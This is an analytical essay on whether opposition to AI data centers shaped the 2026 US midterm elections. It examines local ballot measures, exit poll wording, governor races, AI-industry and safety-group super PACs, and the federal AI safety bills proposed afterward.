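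A complaint about electricity bills can still be partly about a company, if people think they are paying for a rich firm's power. In Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters approved a rule requiring developers of very large data centers to give the community a financial guarantee before they can get certain tax breaks. That was one of the highest shares in the country, and the measure set conditions rather than banning anything. Perry is only one small town, but voters there may have cared as much about who bears the risk as about the building.

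Some of the anger was aimed at local officials. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centers. The Wilmington developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning. They may have wanted to stop the next developer or to rebuke the council. Voters in nearby Ashville overturned their village's agreement with the data center company EdgeConneX by a similar margin.

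Some people were also hostile to the technology and its owners. Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal ran focus groups on the subject, heard people call data centers "soulless" and worry that companies would use them for surveillance. When he explained that data centers also run services such as Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine.

The restrictive side also did better where the ballot text named data centers, winning an average of 76% of the vote, compared with 64% where it didn't. But the second group had only nine measures, and without Harwood its average would have been about 69%. Procedural rules, such as requiring a public vote on any large development, did worst. People who wanted lasting power over big companies should have liked those rules, but some may not have realized they applied to data centers.

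None of the 41 measures would have taxed a data center's profits or given residents a share of them, so these votes can't show whether opponents of data centers also want redistribution. California's Proposition 40, the main vote on taxing tech wealth that day, lost.

### Why polls found both 56% and 1%

Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But when Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choice, 1% named AI. The table shows how the answers varied with the type of question. Most of the figures come from Lundry, but the October NBC poll appears in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the Cygnal figure is from Mills.

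| Poll | What voters did | Share for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Rated the issue a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| NBC exit poll | Rated it crucial | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | Rated it crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Said how much it influenced them ("a lot" or "some") | 57% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Could first say it had no influence | 33% |
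| TrueDot | Picked the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC, October | Picked the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Named what drove their vote | 1% |

The exit polls let people rate each issue separately, and people rated most issues highly. In the NBC poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, compared with 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. On average, voters rated almost four of these five issues that highly.

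Asking voters to pick one issue has the opposite problem, because it records only their first choice. Suppose prices make up 50% of every voter's decision, the president 30% and data centers 20%. Every voter could truthfully call data centers a major factor, but none would pick them as the most important issue.

TrueDot's experiment shows that question wording affects answers even when people are rating a single issue. TrueDot split its sample at random, so the 24-point gap between the halves must come almost entirely from the questions. The first half had to say how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, which assumes some influence, while the second half could first say there was none. OpenAI's sponsorship is less of a concern here, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable regardless of who paid.

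The CBS and NBC figures may not be independent evidence. The two networks have shared an exit poll in past elections, and in 2026 both found that 76% of voters opposed a local data center. The AP Voter Poll also found about three-quarters opposed.

None of these questions measures changed votes. A lifelong Democrat can call data centers crucial even if they only reinforced a decision to vote Democratic. If 1% of all voters switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would move by two points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. So even if Cygnal's 1% is right, AI could have decided a few very close races, but only if most of those voters would otherwise have chosen the other side.

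### Did opponents of data centers switch parties?

CBS News concluded that opposition to data centers benefited Democrats, because most people who opposed the centers voted Democratic. But that would have happened even if nobody had changed their vote.

A pollster could find that opponents of data centers are more likely to vote Democratic even if data centers have no effect on anyone's vote. In a hypothetical electorate of 100 voters, 40 are Democrats, 40 are Republicans and 20 are independents. Democrats and Republicans all vote for their own party, and the independents split evenly, so the election is tied. If opposition to data centers follows the CBS figures for each group, about 75 of the 100 voters are opposed. About 57% of those opponents vote Democratic, compared with about 30% of everyone else, a gap of 27 points.

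CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Party loyalty or other issues mattered more to them. A minority may still have switched parties, and a few percent of Republicans doing so would be enough to change the result of a close race.

Campaigns thought the issue could win votes. They spent $311 million on advertisements that mentioned data centers, across 137 races in 42 states, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Democrats spent $234 million of that and Republicans $71 million. The same article describes a poll by Hart Research for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy. Neither party had an advantage on data centers among voters in competitive districts in August, but Democrats led by 21 points by Election Day.

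The advertisements may have produced that lead. But voters who were moving toward Democrats for other reasons would probably have come to trust them more on many issues, including this one. It would help to know whether the Democratic lead grew faster on data centers than on subjects the party didn't advertise about.

Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. The advertisements may have failed, or candidates in harder races may have been more likely to try them. Reason offers another explanation, that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to attack. In the days before the election, campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that the data center message was performing poorly.

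In October's POLITICO Poll, which the Governors' Wind Energy Coalition reposted, 47% of respondents said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed data centers. In January, supporting construction had been a slight advantage for a candidate. Opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% to 50% over the same period. The poll is good evidence that opinion changed but weaker evidence about votes, because many of the 47% would presumably have voted for the Democrat anyway.

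### Prices, democracy and the president

The University of Massachusetts researchers suggest that Republicans' links to an unpopular AI industry may have contributed to their defeat. That is plausible, but voters had several larger reasons to punish the party. PBS News's *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined. Most voters were worried about the cost of gas and groceries.

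The poll covered all 50 states, and most voters seemed "exhausted and exasperated" by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). These voters had a reason to vote Democratic whether or not a company planned to build a data center nearby. Trump was also one of very few national politicians who still praised data centers, so disliking either him or data centers was a reason to vote Democratic.

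State legislative results support the common-cause view. Bonatesta reports that by November 5, Democrats had gained a net 262 seats and increased their numbers in 33 states, while Republicans had not gained ground in any chamber. Democrats took both chambers in New Hampshire, which has few data centers. A swing that broad probably had mainly national causes, though data centers could have added to it where companies were building them.

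Prices and data centers are also hard to separate. Lundry calls 2026 an affordability election and data centers "the part of it voters could see". Voters could sometimes vote directly on a proposed campus next to a subdivision, but not on grocery prices. In a University of Houston poll, about three-quarters of Texas voters said they would expect to pay more for electricity if a data center opened nearby. Where data centers had raised bills, anger about prices was partly anger about AI. If people blamed data centers that had not raised bills, the AI boom shaped how they explained their discontent but didn't cause it.

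Supporters of the revolt view could also count some of the 90% of voters who rated government corruption as a crucial or major factor, because Democratic strategists had argued that attacking AI companies was a way to campaign against corruption. But the exit pollsters didn't ask voters whose corruption they had in mind, and many were probably thinking of the Trump administration.

### The governor's races

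Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. All three winners had taken tough positions on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Data center construction is concentrated in these states, so the backlash should have been strongest there.

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers until the legislature could act. She tried to win over rural Republicans who worried about ranchland and water. An advertisement she ran in rural areas accused Abbott of "selling you out" to data center companies (Levy 2026, *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics*).

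Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" less than a year before turning against data centers, The Jerusalem Post reported. By August he was telling regulators to make sure data centers didn't raise Texans' bills. Abbott, a conservative Republican seeking reelection, also promised to end a state tax break worth more than $1 billion a year. Ending it would have taken money from technology companies.

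Like Abbott, Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, had gone from recruiting data centers to restricting them. His Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, attacked him over data centers, but he won. The two governors had similar records on the issue, but Abbott, who belonged to the president's party, lost. Two races are only suggestive evidence, and Shapiro was popular for other reasons, but the results fit the common-cause view better than the claim that voters punished politicians for helping the industry.

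Data centers came up in two Ohio contests. Amy Acton won the governor's race against Vivek Ramaswamy, a biotechnology billionaire, so the result can't separate opposition to data centers from opposition to billionaires. In the Senate race, Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. The Republican committee that helps Senate candidates had reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in a memo.

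Ohioans who opposed a local data center favored Brown, according to CBS News (2026), but so did independents, younger voters and people who thought the economy was bad. If 76% of Ohio voters were opposed, the same share as nationally, and Brown won about 52% of the vote, at least three in ten opponents voted for somebody else.

Still, Brown won by five points, so he would have lost if about 2.5% of voters had chosen Husted instead. Data centers were a central theme of the campaign and could plausibly have moved that many people, but grocery prices or Trump could just as plausibly have done so, and we can't tell which did from the result.

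Earlier elections in Georgia had suggested that power prices could help Democrats. In November 2025, they won two seats on the state commission that regulates electricity companies, each with about 60% of the vote. Those elections were a clearer test than the governor's race because the commission mainly deals with energy. The results suggest that voters were angry about bills, but provide little evidence of what they thought of AI firms.

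Looking only at these three states may also overstate how much data centers mattered. According to Climate Power, nine newly elected Democratic governors promised to make data centers use clean energy and cover their own costs, and at least 14 sitting Democratic governors had taken or proposed similar steps. When so many candidates in one party hold a position in a very good year for that party, many of them will win whether or not the position helps. The Jerusalem Post reported that Republican candidates in at least five states had also toughened their language on data centers or proposed restrictions.

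A better test would compare places within a state. If data centers moved votes in Texas, Hinojosa should have improved on the previous Democratic candidate's results more in rural counties with proposed data centers than in similar counties without them. She should also have gained more there than other Democrats on the same ballot did.

The promises were mostly about prices and planning. *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the three new governors promised to reexamine the expansion of data centers. Keeping that promise would not require them to tax billionaires.

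### Money from the AI industry and its critics

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The best known network, Leading the Future, has support from Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. It announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates from both parties. It favors light national rules over separate state laws.

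On the other side, two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First Action to support candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in early 2026. Each group therefore got some of its money from an AI company or its founder, so the contest was not simply between the public and the industry.

Their most prominent fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored one of the first state laws on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future chose Bores as its first public target, and he lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June 2026. Voters didn't necessarily reject AI regulation, since the race had several well-known candidates and Democrats could prefer another one while agreeing with Bores about AI. One advertisement from the network attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company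 that supplies immigration authorities. The use of immigration against him suggests that the industry did not expect its own position on AI to win enough votes.

Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that super PACs favorable to AI struggled to turn their spending into victories in November. Transformer, an AI policy publication, also judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did badly and that groups favoring more safety did well.

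But win rates are weak evidence of influence, because the groups choose their races. Suppose one group supports 20 incumbents who each have a 95% chance of winning. It can expect 19 victories even if its money makes no difference. Another group supports candidates in 20 even races and raises each one's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. It can expect only 12 victories, but that is two more than it could expect without its spending.

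Because of the national swing, a group that backed many Republicans in close races would have had a bad November even if voters had never heard of it. To show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money, researchers would need to compare those candidates with others from the same party in similar districts who did not take it.

Campaign spending can also influence policy without changing who wins. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor a strict AI law, and that effect would not appear in election results. But the attacks made Bores nationally known, and they may have motivated some politicians to take up the issue. Bores went on to found a group that campaigns on AI.

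Republicans seemed to think the industry had become a burden. The party's Senate campaign committee told technology companies in a letter that campaigns "cannot fix the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy", according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. The committee had an incentive to blame others for its candidates' difficulties. But its criticism of some of the country's richest potential donors is striking, and it shows that the backlash could strain the party's alliance with the industry even if it moved few voters.

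### What Congress proposed next

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

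| Proposal | Main difference | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards | None reported |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | None reported |

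The SAFE AI Act comes closest to redistribution because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. It would compensate people for particular injuries but, unlike Bernie Sanders' separate bill for public ownership, would not give a share of AI profits to workers who lose their jobs or to the general public.

This is roughly what the narrow view predicts. After an election in which many candidates attacked technology companies, the leading federal proposals were about safety. They had little to do with what voters had just rejected, since testing an AI model does not lower an electric bill or keep a data center out of a town. It is therefore hard to argue that the local votes led to these bills, especially since polls had shown large majorities for safety rules well before November.

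The bills also reflect what can pass, so they are an imperfect guide to what voters want. Republicans had joined Democrats on AI safety before, and the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer. A tax on AI companies would probably have had none. Any of these proposals would still need Trump's signature after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Legislators who want redistribution may reasonably start with the proposals that have a chance of passing.

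Changes to data center policy will probably come sooner from the states than from Congress. Merino (2026) reported in *Data centers face uphill battle with incoming Democratic governors* that these governors had campaigned on regulating the industry. They can change permits or propose an end to state tax breaks without Congress. Ending the tax breaks would make data center companies pay more. It may also be the easiest form of redistribution for both parties to accept, since Abbott, a Republican, had promised it too.
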